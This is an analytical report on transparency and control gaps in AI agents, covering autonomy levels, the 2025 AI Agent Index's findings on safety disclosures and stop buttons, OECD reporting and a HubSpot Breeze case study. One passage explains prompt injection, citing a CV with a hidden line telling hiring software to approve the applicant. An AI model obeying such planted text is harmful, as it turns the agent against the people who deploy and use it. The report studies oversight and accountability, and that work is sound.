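# Transparency and control gaps in agentic AI systems as capabilities grow

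## AI agents and the parties around them

An AI agent is a system that uses tools to pursue a goal over several steps with limited human input. Its core is a foundation model, a general-purpose AI model such as GPT, Claude or Gemini. Tools such as a web browser, a command line, an email account or a company's customer database let the system act outside a conversation. Most of the best-known agents reached the market in 2024 and 2025, and people use them to write software, fill in forms, book appointments and buy things. Agents do much of this work on websites and computers that belong to someone else. The people affected often cannot tell who operates an agent, how it was tested or what it did, and each company involved controls only part of its behaviour.

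The term "AI agent" has no settled meaning. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) compares two company definitions. OpenAI describes agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic stresses that the model directs its own process and tool use. This vagueness has practical effects. Lassiter and Bent cite a study by Shome and colleagues in which participants were unsure how far an agent would go after they prompted it, and some misunderstood when they had to take over.

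### What separates an agent from a chatbot

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026), a survey of thirty prominent products, left the definition of an agent open but set four conditions, all of which a product had to meet. The system must be autonomous enough to make consequential decisions without continuous input from the user. It must handle complex goals, which in practice meant making at least three tool calls to carry out a request that does not spell out the steps. It must be able to act on its environment by choosing tools and changing things on a computer as well as reading them. It must also be general enough to cope with vague instructions and unfamiliar tasks.

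A plain chatbot can say which cartridge fits a given printer, but a person then has to buy it. Harm from a chatbot likewise usually requires a human to act on its answer, whereas an agent can cause harm directly. The difference between chatbots and agents is a matter of degree, and one product can be both. ChatGPT Agent, one of the thirty, answered questions and operated websites from the same chat window, so Staufer and colleagues warn that users may not anticipate which requests will trigger real-world actions.

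Underneath, most of the work is a loop. A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. The rest falls to the scaffold, the software around the model that gives it instructions, tools, memory and permissions. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes how this works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent:

1. The scaffold assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools, a description of what the agent may do and the user's request.
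2. The model produces either a message to the user or a request for a tool call, such as "run this command".
3. If it is a tool call, the scaffold carries it out and adds the result to the prompt.
4. The scaffold sends the longer prompt back to the model, and the cycle repeats until the model produces a message to the user.

One request can set off hundreds of tool calls. When the prompt grows too long, Codex replaces it with a condensed version, so the model no longer works from the full history.

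The scaffold also holds the agent's permissions, which may not cover everything. Codex confines its own command-line tool to a sandbox, an area with restricted access to files and the network. External tools that the user connects fall outside the sandbox and, as Bolin notes, have to enforce their own limits. Many of these tools connect through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* presents as an open standard for linking AI systems to data sources. A company offers its data through an MCP "server", and an agent connects to it as a "client". Anthropic released the protocol in November 2024 and handed it to the Agentic AI Foundation, under the Linux Foundation, in December 2025. McCaffrey (2026) reports in *MCP Graduates to Enterprise Infrastructure* that the July 2026 revision was the largest since launch and tightened the rules on authorisation.

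No permission setting removes an agent's vulnerability to prompt injection, in which someone places text in a web page, email or file and the agent that reads it wrongly treats it as an instruction. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's software to approve the candidate for interview. Such attacks are possible because the outside text enters the same prompt as the user's instructions, and a language model predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far, with no built-in boundary between instructions and data. David C therefore expects that developers may never fully prevent these attacks, and advises them to limit what a deceived system can do.

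### Five levels of autonomy

Agents differ a great deal in how often they involve a person. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, sort them into five levels, each named after the role left to the user. The idea has precedents: the *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), which adopts the five levels, traces such scales back to one that Sheridan and Verplank drew up for remote-controlled work under the sea. In everyday terms the levels look like this:

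- L1, operator: the user directs the work and the agent helps on request. An email program offers to finish a sentence and waits for the writer to accept.
- L2, collaborator: user and agent share the planning and the work, and the user can take over at any time. Someone plans a holiday in a shared document, choosing hotels while the agent compares trains.
- L3, consultant: the agent leads and asks for preferences. The user can comment or pause the run, but may have no way to take over directly. An agent draws up a week of meals and checks which dishes the children will eat.
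- L4, approver: the agent turns to the user only when it is stuck or about to do something consequential. It finds a dentist's appointment, fills in the form and asks for one confirmation before booking.
- L5, observer: the user can read a log and press an emergency off-switch, and that is all. An agent reorders washing powder whenever the cupboard runs low.

Feng and colleagues treat the level of autonomy as a design decision, separate from how capable the agent is. To show this, they describe one imaginary agent at all five levels, changing only the user's involvement. The model, the tools and the request, for a report on the economic impact of generative AI, stay the same. They also separate autonomy from the range of things an agent can do. For example, a program that can only use a calculator but runs unattended all day is highly autonomous but can do very little.

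Separating capability from autonomy is useful but harder to maintain in commercial products than in theory. Feng and colleagues accept that capability influences autonomy, and an agent that rarely fails gives its user little reason to keep checking each step. L4 looks especially fragile because it works only if the agent can reliably tell which actions are consequential and the user reads requests before approving them. Feng and colleagues list both as open problems.

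### Who sees what when an agent buys a printer cartridge

Suppose an employee of a small firm asks an agent to buy a black cartridge for the office printer, for less than $40. Five parties are involved. The model developer trained the foundation model. The agent builder turned it into a product, and may be the same company. The deployer is the organisation that configures the agent and puts it to work, here the firm, which has set up a shop account and a payment card. The user is the person whose instructions the agent follows, here the employee. The site operator runs the website that the agent visits, here the shop. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) instead uses "deployer" for whoever runs the agent and serves it to users, which here would be the agent builder.

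OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, a help page for a current product, shows roughly how the purchase would go. The agent works in a browser on a remote computer and, by default, asks before it opens a new website. It pauses at the sign-in page, where the employee types the password into a form whose contents the model does not receive. It asks again before it pays. The employee can take over the browser, and the shop can block the agent. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent*, the help page for a product that OpenAI has since withdrawn, states that chats, browsing history and screenshots stayed in the user's history until the user deleted them, and were removed from OpenAI's systems within 90 days of that deletion.

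With a separate company as model developer, the positions are roughly these:

| Party | What it can see | What it can stop | What record it keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | The prompts and tool results that the scaffold sends to the model | It can refuse a request or close the builder's account | Logs of requests, unless the contract rules them out |
| Agent builder | The instruction and every step the agent takes | It can pause the run, block a site or require a confirmation | Chat, browsing history, screenshots |
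| Deployer (the firm) | The conversation, but perhaps not each click | It can switch the agent off or limit its apps and sites | A log of conversations, the card statement |
| User (the employee) | The conversation, the requests for approval, the browser when taking over | The employee can refuse a site or a payment, take over, or end the task | The conversation, until deletion |
| Site operator (the shop) | Visits to its own pages, the account, the order | It can block traffic that it recognises as automated, or cancel the order | Server logs, the order |

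Suppose the wrong cartridge arrives. The shop has an order from the firm's account, possibly with no sign that software placed it. It never saw the instruction and does not know which other shops the agent looked at. The firm has the instruction and the charge, but may not have the page where the agent's choice went wrong. The agent builder has a record of every step, but cannot inspect the model, which another company trained.

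Each of these is a transparency gap, meaning that an affected party cannot find out everything it needs to know about an agent. A control gap exists when no affected or responsible party can limit, stop or undo what an agent does.

Transparency gaps and control gaps can each occur without the other. Enterprise customers of ChatGPT agent could switch it off for their whole workspace and ask OpenAI to block particular sites, but their compliance logs showed the conversation and not the agent's individual actions, such as what it clicked on.

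The opposite case, in which the purchase is fully visible but nobody can prevent or reverse it, requires more to go wrong. Suppose the agent starts to order forty cartridges while the employee watches every click. The product has no stop button, nobody at the agent builder is on duty, and the shop dispatches at once and takes no returns. Staufer and colleagues found two browser agents that gave users no way to be involved during a run. Whether that is a full control gap depends on what the builder and the site can still do.

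### Three unsolved problems

Staufer and colleagues end their survey with three difficulties they expect to matter more as agents become more capable. One is divided responsibility. If an agent orders the wrong printer cartridge, the cause may be a model error, a scaffold that dropped the printer's model number when it shortened the prompt, the firm's settings, or a misleading product page. A different party controls each of these, and none can check what the others control.

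The rules for how AI agents use websites are also unsettled. Websites have long used a file named robots.txt to state which automated visitors may fetch which pages. Each visitor looks up the rules listed under its own name, so the system depends on visitors identifying themselves truthfully and complying. Koster devised the method in 1994 for crawlers, the programs search engines use to work through whole sites. In *RFC 9309*, the technical standard for the file, Koster, Illyes and colleagues describe rules that crawlers "are requested to honor" and add that these are "not a form of access authorization". People dispute, and now litigate, whether the rules bind an agent that opens one page for one customer.

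A system card is a developer's published report on how it tested a model or product and what it found. Most system cards are about the model, and only four of the thirty products in the Index had one for the agent itself. This gap matters because a model that behaves well in conversation may behave differently when it has a browser, a stored login and a company payment card, so an agent-specific evaluation has to test that combination.

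### Identifiers, monitoring and logs

Developers can design AI agents to record their own activity automatically, which should make agents easier to follow than people in one respect. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) makes this point but adds that visibility into agents remains limited. Chan and colleagues had already proposed three kinds of measures to improve that visibility.

An agent identifier is a marker on an agent's output that shows the recipient an agent is involved and, in stricter versions, which agent it is. In a request to a website, it could be as simple as an extra line in the header. It could also point to an "agent card" that lists the underlying model, its test results, the agent's permissions and the people responsible for it. The cartridge shop could then refuse agents that have no identifier, or use the card to find out whom to contact about a strange order.

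Real-time monitoring checks an agent's actions as they happen. A monitor could hold the order for forty cartridges until the employee confirms it, much as a bank suspends a card after an unusual payment. Because the check must be immediate, Chan and colleagues think it works best for clear rules, such as spending caps and limits on tools. It doesn't require storing the data, which matters to business customers who forbid their suppliers to keep logs.

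Activity logs record an agent's inputs and outputs for later investigation. The builder's log would show how the agent came to choose the wrong cartridge, and the shop's log would show what the agent did on the site. Of the three measures, only monitoring intervenes in a run by itself. Identifiers and logs supply information, but someone needs the power to act on it.

Identifiers, monitoring and activity logs can all reduce privacy, because a detailed record of what an agent did for someone is also a record of that person's affairs. Chan and colleagues therefore want more detailed records for riskier activities. They also concede that the scheme relies on companies that run agents for their customers. A user can download an agent and run it on a private computer, where no such company can attach an identifier, monitor the agent or keep a log. Cloud companies might notice very large deployments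 of this kind, but they would be unlikely to notice a single agent on a laptop.

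## The 2025 AI Agent Index: what thirty products disclose

Identifiers, monitoring and logs help outsiders only where companies adopt them and disclose that they have. For the 2025 AI Agent Index, published in February 2026, Staufer and colleagues checked what the public could learn about how thirty prominent agents work, who can stop them, how they identify themselves and how they performed in safety tests. They found a good deal about features and much less about safety. Some of their counts are firm, but others are weaker evidence than they appear because they show only that the team could find nothing published.

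### How the team chose and described the products

The team began by asking ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, all in research mode, for the most significant agents on the market. This produced 95 candidates. The researchers compared the list with the first edition of the Index and two other public lists, and consulted two experts on Chinese AI to catch omissions. A product then had to meet three sets of criteria:

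- Agency: it met the four conditions set out earlier, with autonomy of at least L2.
- Impact: one sign of importance was enough. It could be 10,000 online searches, 20,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub, a developer worth at least $1 billion, or a developer that had, for example, joined the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.
- Practicality: members of the public could use it for general tasks without software engineering skills.

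The 2025 AI Agent Index excluded tools that only write code, such as GitHub Copilot, because it required products to handle general tasks. It included Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, because people can also use it for other work on a computer.

Thirty products met the selection criteria for the AI Agent Index. Its website lists them under 22 companies, with five from OpenAI, three from Google and two each from Anthropic and Perplexity. They fall into three groups. Chat agents work from a conversation, browser agents operate web pages or a device's screen, and enterprise products let a business build agents for its own workflows.

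| Group | Products | Examples | Typical autonomy | Safety entries with no public information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 12 | ChatGPT Agent, Claude Code, Manus | L1 to L3 | 42 of 96 (44%) |
| Browser | 5 | Perplexity Comet, ChatGPT Atlas, Opera Neon | L4 to L5 | 24 of 40 (60%) |
| Enterprise | 13 | Microsoft Copilot Studio, Salesforce Agentforce | L1 to L2 during set-up, L3 to L5 in use | 69 of 104 (66%) |

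Seven of the researchers filled in 45 fields for each product, 1,350 entries in all. Each researcher handled the same fields for all thirty products, so the same person judged, for example, every stop button. A second researcher reviewed each entry, and the team settled 37 disagreements by discussion. The team also had GPT-5.2 search the web for possible errors and checked its suggestions by hand.

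The 2025 AI Agent Index is based on public documentation, websites, demonstrations, papers and company policies. The researchers opened accounts where they could, but they ran no experiments. They did not test whether agents stopped when a user pressed a stop button mid-task, or how agents identified themselves to the websites they visited.

On 12 December 2025 the team sent each company its draft entries and asked for corrections by 11 January 2026. About 23% replied in some form, and the team received substantive comments on only 4 of the 30 products. The four weeks included the year-end holidays, which may explain why some companies didn't reply. The entries describe the products as of 31 December 2025.

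### Safety information is scarce, and test results are scarcer

The 2025 AI Agent Index found no information for 227 of its 1,350 entries. Of these, 135 were among the 240 safety entries, so 56% of the safety entries were empty, compared with about 8% of the rest. The safety entries cover eight fields for each product: guardrails, sandboxing, the risks the company evaluated, its internal test results, third-party testing, benchmark scores, rewards for reporting security flaws, and known incidents.

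Enterprise products had the largest share of gaps. Their builders often supply optional guardrails that the customer has to switch on, and they tend to treat safety as a matter of compliance and data security. Only 5 of the 30 products had no documented compliance standard, such as the security certifications SOC 2 and ISO 27001, while 10 had no documented AI safety framework. A firm that wants an agent to handle its invoices can therefore usually find out which security standards the builder meets, but will have more trouble finding out how the agent behaves when an invoice contains a hidden instruction.

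Safety results were harder to find than policies. The 2025 AI Agent Index found no internal safety results for 25 of the 30 products and no information on third-party testing for 23. Nine products had published capability benchmark scores, often without matching safety results.

The most quoted safety figure comes from the *Further Details* page of the AI Agent Index website, which reports that only 4 of the 13 agents with "frontier levels of autonomy" disclosed any safety evaluation of the agent itself. The four are ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. The page does not name the other nine or define that level of autonomy, so readers cannot check the total of 13.

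Even the figure of four is uncertain. Staufer and colleagues credit all four products with a system card for the agent in their findings and discussion, but their case study of ChatGPT Agent counts only two, ChatGPT Agent and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. They do not explain the difference. One reason may be that some of the system cards cover a model rather than an agent. The evaluation fields in their sample entry for Claude Code cite the system card for Claude Opus 4.5, which is a model, and their guide tells annotators not to count tests of a model alone "unless properly contextualized". Gemini 2.5 Computer Use does not appear under that name among the thirty products on the AI Agent Index website, where Google's entries are Gemini, Gemini CLI and Gemini Enterprise.

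"At most four" is therefore the safer reading. All four candidates come from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, which built ten of the thirty products. The team found no agent-specific system card for any of the other twenty, and this holds whichever count is right.

The total of 135 needs a smaller correction, because an empty entry for "known incidents" may mean that nobody had reported one. Eight of the 30 products had a known incident or reported security concern, so up to 22 of the 135 empty entries could be of this kind. Without that field, at least 54% of the safety entries would still be empty.

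The incidents field also makes the number of completed fields a poor score for individual products, because a product with no publicly reported incidents or concerns could not have information in all eight fields. Claude Code was the only product that did, and its incident entry refers to an AI-orchestrated cyber-espionage campaign. The products from Manus and Moonshot AI had information in one field each. For Manus, that is presumably the incidents field, since it is among the eight products with reported incidents or concerns.

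### Stop buttons and approvals

Twenty of the 30 products documented a way to pause or stop the agent. Four could run autonomously with no documented way to stop them: Alibaba MobileAgent, HubSpot Breeze, IBM watsonx and n8n. Some enterprise platforms offered only the option to stop every agent or withdraw the deployment. A business whose invoicing agent sends wrong amounts might then have to shut down its customer service agent as well.

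Being able to stop an agent matters most when nobody is watching it. Six enterprise products could start work in response to an event, such as an incoming email, and finish it without human involvement. Two of them, IBM watsonx and n8n, are also among the four products without a documented way to stop them. Based on their documentation, these two come closest to a control gap of all the products in the Index.

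What users could see and approve also varied:

- Ten products showed detailed records of the agent's actions along with its reasoning, and six showed a summary of the reasoning without the detailed actions.
- Three agents that work through a command line asked for confirmation before sensitive steps, such as editing a file or running a command.
- Four browser agents asked only at high-risk steps, such as signing in or paying.
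- Five products had a "watch mode" for following critical actions live.

For many enterprise products, the team could not tell from public information whether a customer can monitor individual runs.

These findings are less secure than those on safety tests. Companies have an obvious place to publish test results, and if the results are not there, outsiders do not have them. But a product may have a stop button that its documentation does not mention, and the documentation may also leave out ways for the builder, the deployer or a website to cut the agent off. The twenty documented controls may not all work, since the team did not check them, and stopping an agent does not undo what it has already done.

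The autonomy levels also need careful reading. For platforms on which customers build their own agents, the researchers described the most capable version a customer could readily set up, and many businesses may choose something more cautious. Group labels also hide differences between products. The paper's text puts browser agents at L4 to L5, but one of its charts places ChatGPT Atlas, one of the five browser agents, at L2 to L4.

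### Telling people and websites that an agent is involved

An agent can identify itself as AI to a person, for instance in an email, or to a website's computers. The 2025 AI Agent Index found that 21 of the 30 products had no documented default of telling users or third parties that they were dealing with AI. These products don't necessarily conceal it, since enterprise platforms generally leave disclosure to the business that deploys the agent. The builder's documentation would look the same whether or not that business added a clear notice to every message.

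Websites identify visiting software by signs such as the user-agent string, a short text that names the browser, and the IP address each request comes from. Seven products published stable user-agent strings and IP address ranges that a site could check. Six used Chrome-like strings and home or local IP addresses, so their visits looked like ordinary human traffic. Only ChatGPT Agent, since withdrawn, signed its requests cryptographically.

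An agent's traffic can resemble a person's without any intent to deceive. An agent that runs in a browser on someone's own computer, for example, will normally use that computer's address. In other cases the resemblance is a selling point. Browser Use advertises that its agent gets past anti-bot systems and browses "like a human". The printer cartridge shop cannot distinguish between the two cases using the traffic alone.

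For 16 of the 30 products, the 2025 AI Agent Index found no clear company statement on whether the agent follows robots.txt, how it handles CAPTCHAs (the puzzles meant to keep software out) or how it gains access to sites. The companies behind six products said their crawlers respect robots.txt, but this may not apply to their agents.

### What an empty entry can prove

The researchers used two labels for missing information. "None found" meant they found nothing public, and "None" meant they confirmed that the feature did not exist. Their overview chart gives both the same colour, and the headline totals do not separate them. A company that never tested its agent could therefore look identical to one that tested it for months in private.

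*Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, the University of Cambridge's announcement of the study, goes further than this evidence allows when it describes developers as "withholding evidence" of their safety practices. Some developers may be doing so, but others may not have any such evidence.

The shop, the employee and a regulator without special access are equally uninformed whether safety test results are secret or do not exist. The Index therefore supports the conclusion that outsiders could not find basic safety information about most of these products, but it does not show that most of them had never undergone safety tests. Many also run on models whose developers publish their own tests, which the team deliberately did not credit to the agent.

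Findings based on what companies did publish are more reliable. For example, almost every product relies on the GPT, Claude or Gemini model families. A fault in one family could affect many products at once, but Staufer and colleagues point out that evaluators can also focus on a handful of models.

The counts are not weighted by use. ChatGPT and a little-known workflow tool each count as one product, so "21 of 30" does not estimate how many agent messages arrive without a notice. Search figures would be poor weights because they undercount agents built into larger products. The largest AI companies reported the most about safety, so the average user may be better informed than the average product suggests, but the Index has no usage data to test this.

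The selection leaves out agents that companies use only internally and specialised tools for fields such as law. Staufer and colleagues expect the internal agents of leading AI companies to be much more opaque than products on sale, so including them would make the overall picture worse. It is unclear whether including specialised tools would improve or worsen it. The researchers also read only English and Mandarin sources. They found a safety framework for only 1 in 5 Chinese products, but caution that this may reflect a lack of public documents.

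Staufer and colleagues infer that voluntary reporting is insufficient and that structured requirements may be needed. Their counts support the first claim, at least for 2025. The Index was not designed to show whether compulsory reporting would produce better tests or just longer documents.

Later versions have changed little. The main counts stayed the same in the peer-reviewed paper that Staufer and colleagues published at ACM FAccT on 25 June 2026, and IBM watsonx was still among the four products with no documented way to stop the agent. The project's website still presented the 2025 edition that month. A correction form remains open. The team incorporated the companies' early comments into the entries, but it promised to keep the correspondence confidential, so outsiders cannot see which entries changed as a result.

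### Why the first Index does not give a trend

The earlier edition, *The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025), covered 67 systems as they stood on 31 December 2024, with 33 fields for each. It recorded a public safety policy for 13 systems (19%), internal safety evaluations for 5 (7.5%) and external ones for 6 (9%). Information about use was much easier to find, as 47 systems had public documentation and 33 had released code.

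The first Index's figures are not directly comparable with the later ones. It found safety policies for 19% of systems, while 15 of the 30 products in the 2025 Index, or 50%, referred to a safety framework. But the first Index included 18 academic projects, and research groups rarely publish corporate safety policies. Removing those projects would raise the first figure to as much as 27%, with no change in any company's behaviour.

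Other changes also affect the comparison. The first edition covered many specialised agents for programming and research, along with a few systems that leading companies had announced but not yet released. The second covered only general-purpose products that the public could use, and its criteria favoured prominent or valuable companies. Casper and colleagues had left out IBM watsonx because they did not consider it meaningfully more agentic than an ordinary chatbot. It qualified a year later under the new criteria, though the product may also have changed. Only nine fields stayed exactly the same between editions.

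Measuring a trend would require asking the same questions about the same products over time, but in both editions' samples, companies published more about what their agents could do than about how safe they were. Casper and colleagues also saw a danger in measuring disclosure at all, because companies could learn to fill in the fields with perfunctory statements. Partly for that reason, they did not score developers.

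### What organisations report about themselves

Other evidence comes from organisations that volunteer to describe their own practices. The G7 countries began the Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) in 2023, and it produced a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. At the G7's request, the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation for economic policy, set up a public reporting framework to go with the code. The OECD launched version 2.0 of the framework on 28 May 2026, partly to attract smaller firms. The new version covers companies that deploy AI as well as those that develop it, and it includes direct questions about agents. The OECD's *Inside AI risk management* (2026) counts 31 reports from June to September 2026. A fuller analysis will include those that arrive by 15 January 2027.

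Of the 31 organisations, 26 build or deploy agents. In the OECD's *Governing agentic AI*, a post of 1 December 2026, Russo and Choi summarise what those 26 reported:

- 20 (77%) had specific practices for identifying risks from agents.
- 16 (62%) described how they deal with agents in risk management over a system's lifetime.
- 8 (31%) described assessing the whole system, including its tools, data, memory, connections and surroundings, as well as the model.

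One reporting organisation, a micro-enterprise, checks which tools and connectors each AI product can access and what it could do "without human action".

The Index's finding that 25 of 30 products had no published safety results and the 77% of HAIP organisations reporting risk practices can both be true, because a company may honestly report that it reviews every agent before release without publishing what it finds. The samples also differ. Staufer and colleagues chose prominent products whether or not the companies cooperated, while the HAIP organisations volunteered and so probably pay more attention to governance than the average company does.

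The third figure is more consistent with the Index. Only 8 of the 26 described an assessment of the whole system, and Staufer and colleagues found few published tests of whole agents. This suggests that assessing the whole agent was still a minority practice in 2026, even among organisations willing to report. Again, some organisations may assess the whole system without having said so in their answers.

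The HAIP reports are also written by the organisations they describe. In a review of the framework, the research institute Brookings says that verification of the reported information should be strengthened. For now, readers can compare the reports but have little way to check whether organisations do what they say.

Hickok, Iida and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 organisations for the OECD report *Agentic AI in organisations*. According to a summary on the Korean developer forum PyTorchKR, none had deployed agents with unlimited autonomy. They usually limited what agents could work on and required a person to approve irreversible actions, such as making payments or deleting data. If that is typical, many enterprise agents run well below the highest level of autonomy their platforms allow. But the sample may be unrepresentative, because only 25 of the 74 organisations approached agreed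 to take part, nine of those were Japanese, and organisations that gave their agents unlimited autonomy may have been less willing to discuss it.

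## HubSpot Breeze: an agent built from several companies' parts

HubSpot sells software that businesses use to keep customer records, send marketing emails and answer support requests. Its Breeze agents, one of the thirty products in the 2025 AI Agent Index, show how responsibility for an agent is divided among companies. A Breeze agent combines another company's model with HubSpot's software and the settings of the business that uses it, whereas OpenAI supplied both the model and the scaffold of ChatGPT Agent. Staufer and colleagues describe a Breeze agent as a joint product in which neither HubSpot nor the business can fully control or see what the other contributes.

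### Five layers

Suppose the shop that sold the printer cartridge now uses Breeze's customer agent to answer buyers' questions. That makes the shop a deployer as well as a site operator.

The first layer is the foundation model. At the end of 2025, Staufer and colleagues found that Breeze supported only OpenAI models and that HubSpot's system selected the model automatically. HubSpot now seems to use more providers. Its April 2026 list of companies that process its customers' data includes OpenAI, Amazon and Google as AI providers, and HubSpot also uses its own models. The list doesn't show which providers each agent uses, so the shop can't tell from it which model writes its replies.

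HubSpot's scaffold includes templates for common jobs, which a business completes by filling in fields instead of writing code. HubSpot's *Use assistants and agents in Breeze studio* (April 2026) explains that customers can read a pre-built agent's default instructions and add their own, but cannot edit the defaults or remove the default tools.

According to HubSpot's *Set up the customer agent* (October 2026), the shop then chooses the agent's personality, such as "professional" or "witty", and the material the agent answers from, which can include up to 5,000 pages of the shop's website. The shop also decides which actions the agent may take and when it should pass a conversation to staff.

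Connected tools form the fourth layer. HubSpot compares a tool to a function in a computer program. The agent passes in values, such as an order number, and gets a result back. HubSpot's *Create and customize agents in the agent builder* (July 2026) describes custom agents that can browse the web and connect to outside systems through MCP. Breeze now fits less well with Staufer and colleagues' view that its focus on a company's internal databases created a natural sandbox.

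The last party is the buyer who receives the answer. HubSpot's *Understand the customer agent* (August 2026) explains that the chat window is labeled "Powered by AI" and that the agent gives its sources when it can answer. The buyer therefore knows that software wrote the reply, but not whose model it used or what instructions the shop gave it.

### From supervised design to unattended work

Staufer and colleagues placed Breeze at L1 to L3 while a business designs an agent and at L5 once events trigger it. During design, an employee writes the agent's instructions, tests it with questions and corrects its answers. After that, a change in the customer database can start the agent with nobody watching. The Index lists six enterprise products that work this way. Breeze is not among them, although the case study describes the same behaviour, so the count may be too low.

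The range of possible triggers has since grown. HubSpot's *Create workflows in Agent Hub* (November 2026) lists schedules, Slack messages and Google Sheets among them. An agent's output can also determine what the workflow does next. In an example from HubSpot's *Run agents using workflows* (September 2026), an agent sorts customer records into categories and the workflow then treats each category differently. If the agent puts a loyal customer in the wrong category, the later steps may run before anyone notices. HubSpot limits this workflow action to 500 runs a day, which is still a lot for a small shop.

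Agents in the same business can also interfere with each other. HubSpot's announcement of a central place to manage agents, *Meet Agent Hub and Agent Builder*, describes a case in which a sales agent contacts a customer while a service agent is handling that customer's complaint, and neither has information about what the other is doing.

The approval setting offers some protection. Staufer and colleagues found that Breeze required approval for actions by default, but that automatically triggered agents could run in the background without it. The trade publication Rework reports that in March 2026 HubSpot let administrators require a review before an agent changes a customer record, or skip the review for certain changes. HubSpot's April instructions describe a switch for this but not its default position, so it is unclear whether Breeze still requires approval by default. Custom agents are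 also limited to reading information until someone gives them permission to change it, according to HubSpot's *Run agents and review output* (September 2026).

However, the review switch applies to changes to records, and the customer agent can give a wrong answer in a chat without changing any record. In live mode, the agent answers buyers directly. To check answers before they go out, the shop would have to use a different mode, in which the agent drafts replies for staff to send, edit or dismiss.

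### Wrong terms after a model update

Suppose the shop accepts returns of unopened cartridges only. The week after HubSpot moves the agent to a newer model, a buyer asks whether they can return an opened cartridge, and the agent says yes.

The example is invented, but such model changes do happen. Digital Applied, a digital agency, reports that HubSpot changed the default model for Breeze from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5 on 12 January 2026 and automatically switched some agents, but not the customer agent.

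The fault could lie in any layer, though the timing points most obviously to the new model. Some entries below come from HubSpot's and OpenAI's documents, and others are inferences from what each party operates.

| Layer | Possible cause | Relevant log | Who can stop it | Who can fix it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model (OpenAI) | The new model overlooks the word "unopened" | Possibly none, if OpenAI retains no data | OpenAI can suspend HubSpot's access, which would affect many other customers | OpenAI, in a later version |
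| Scaffold (HubSpot) | Instructions that suited the old model work badly with the new one | HubSpot's record of the run | HubSpot can disable the agent or change its model | HubSpot |
| Configuration (the shop) | An old returns page is still among the agent's sources | The conversation and the sources cited | The shop can pause the agent | The shop can correct its sources and contact the buyer |
| Connected tool (its operator) | The order system wrongly lists the cartridge as unopened | The tool's record of the request | The operator or the shop can cut the connection | The operator |
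| Recipient (the buyer) | The question leaves out that the cartridge is open | A copy of the chat, if the buyer saved one | The buyer can ask for a human, but cannot stop the agent | The buyer can only report the error |

OpenAI may have no log because HubSpot requires its AI providers to keep no customer data "wherever possible". This protects the buyer's privacy but removes a record that could help explain the error.

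The shop can act fastest. According to HubSpot's current instructions, it can pause the customer agent at any time and turn off a workflow. The Index had found no documented stop option for Breeze, so HubSpot may have added these controls or only documented them better. The controls prevent new work, but the instructions do not explain how to cancel a run already in progress.

Finding the cause is harder. The shop can repeat the buyer's question in HubSpot's test window and see which sources the agent used and why it answered as it did. If an old returns page appears there, that page is probably the cause. If the sources are correct, the shop would need to ask the old model the same question, and HubSpot's instructions don't describe a way to do that. HubSpot could make the comparison if it still had access to the old model.

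The shop may not know that the model has changed. HubSpot gives customers who sign up for email notices at least 30 days' warning when it adds or replaces a data processor, or when a processor materially changes its services. A new model from the same supplier may not require this notice. HubSpot's *Product Specific Terms* let it change its AI features at any time, even in ways that materially reduce what they do. The shop can best protect itself by keeping a set of questions about its own policies and regularly running it through HubSpot's batch testing tool.

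The agent's performance figures could also count the error as a success. HubSpot counts a conversation as resolved if the agent has shared a source or performed an action and the buyer does not trigger a handoff to a person within 72 hours. A buyer who believes the wrong answer has no reason to ask for a person. Later complaints do not change the status, and HubSpot charges the shop for the conversation.

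This is a transparency gap for everyone involved. It doesn't have to become a control gap, because the shop can pause the agent and accept the return. But someone at the shop has to notice the problem first, and by then other buyers may have received the same answer.

### Contracts pass responsibility to the deployer

HubSpot's terms make the shop responsible for whatever the agent generates from the shop's material. They also advise the shop to review all AI output independently before using or sharing it. The shop can do this when the agent drafts replies for staff, but not in live mode, where the agent sends replies before anyone at the shop has read them.

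OpenAI's standard terms place a similar duty on businesses that build on its models. Its *Business Terms*, apparently an older version, make the customer solely responsible for its use of outputs and for checking them, with human review where appropriate. OpenAI does not promise accuracy, and with some exceptions it limits each side's liability to what the customer paid over the previous twelve months. OpenAI's later services agreement also makes the customer solely responsible for its use of outputs.

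Unless HubSpot has negotiated a different contract, OpenAI's terms pass responsibility to HubSpot, and HubSpot's terms pass it to the shop, which knows the least about the model. HubSpot also disclaims responsibility for third-party products that a customer connects, so the shop would have to take up a fault in the order system with that system's supplier.

Model developers do accept some responsibility for output. In its *Service terms*, updated on 13 November 2026, OpenAI agrees to cover API customers (businesses that connect their own software to its models) against claims that output infringes someone's intellectual property. This coverage has exceptions, and it would not help a shop whose agent had misstated the returns policy.

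Other agent builders put similar duties on their customers. A 2025 Salesforce AI policy makes customers responsible for deciding whether their use of the technology is safe. It also requires customers to tell people when they are dealing directly with an automated system, unless a human is involved.

These contracts divide responsibility among the companies, but the buyer has not signed any of them. Whether the shop has to honour the agent's answer depends on the law that governs the sale, not on the shop's agreement with HubSpot.

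### What a certificate covers

Staufer and colleagues found that HubSpot had compliance documentation for SOC 2 and for HIPAA, the US law on health data. The security firm Packetlabs had also run a penetration test, but HubSpot had not published the test's methods or results.

A SOC 2 audit examines a company's controls for protecting its systems and data. It can help a shop decide whether to trust HubSpot with customer records. But HubSpot could pass with no faults even though its agent gave the buyer the wrong terms, because that error involved no break-in or data leak.

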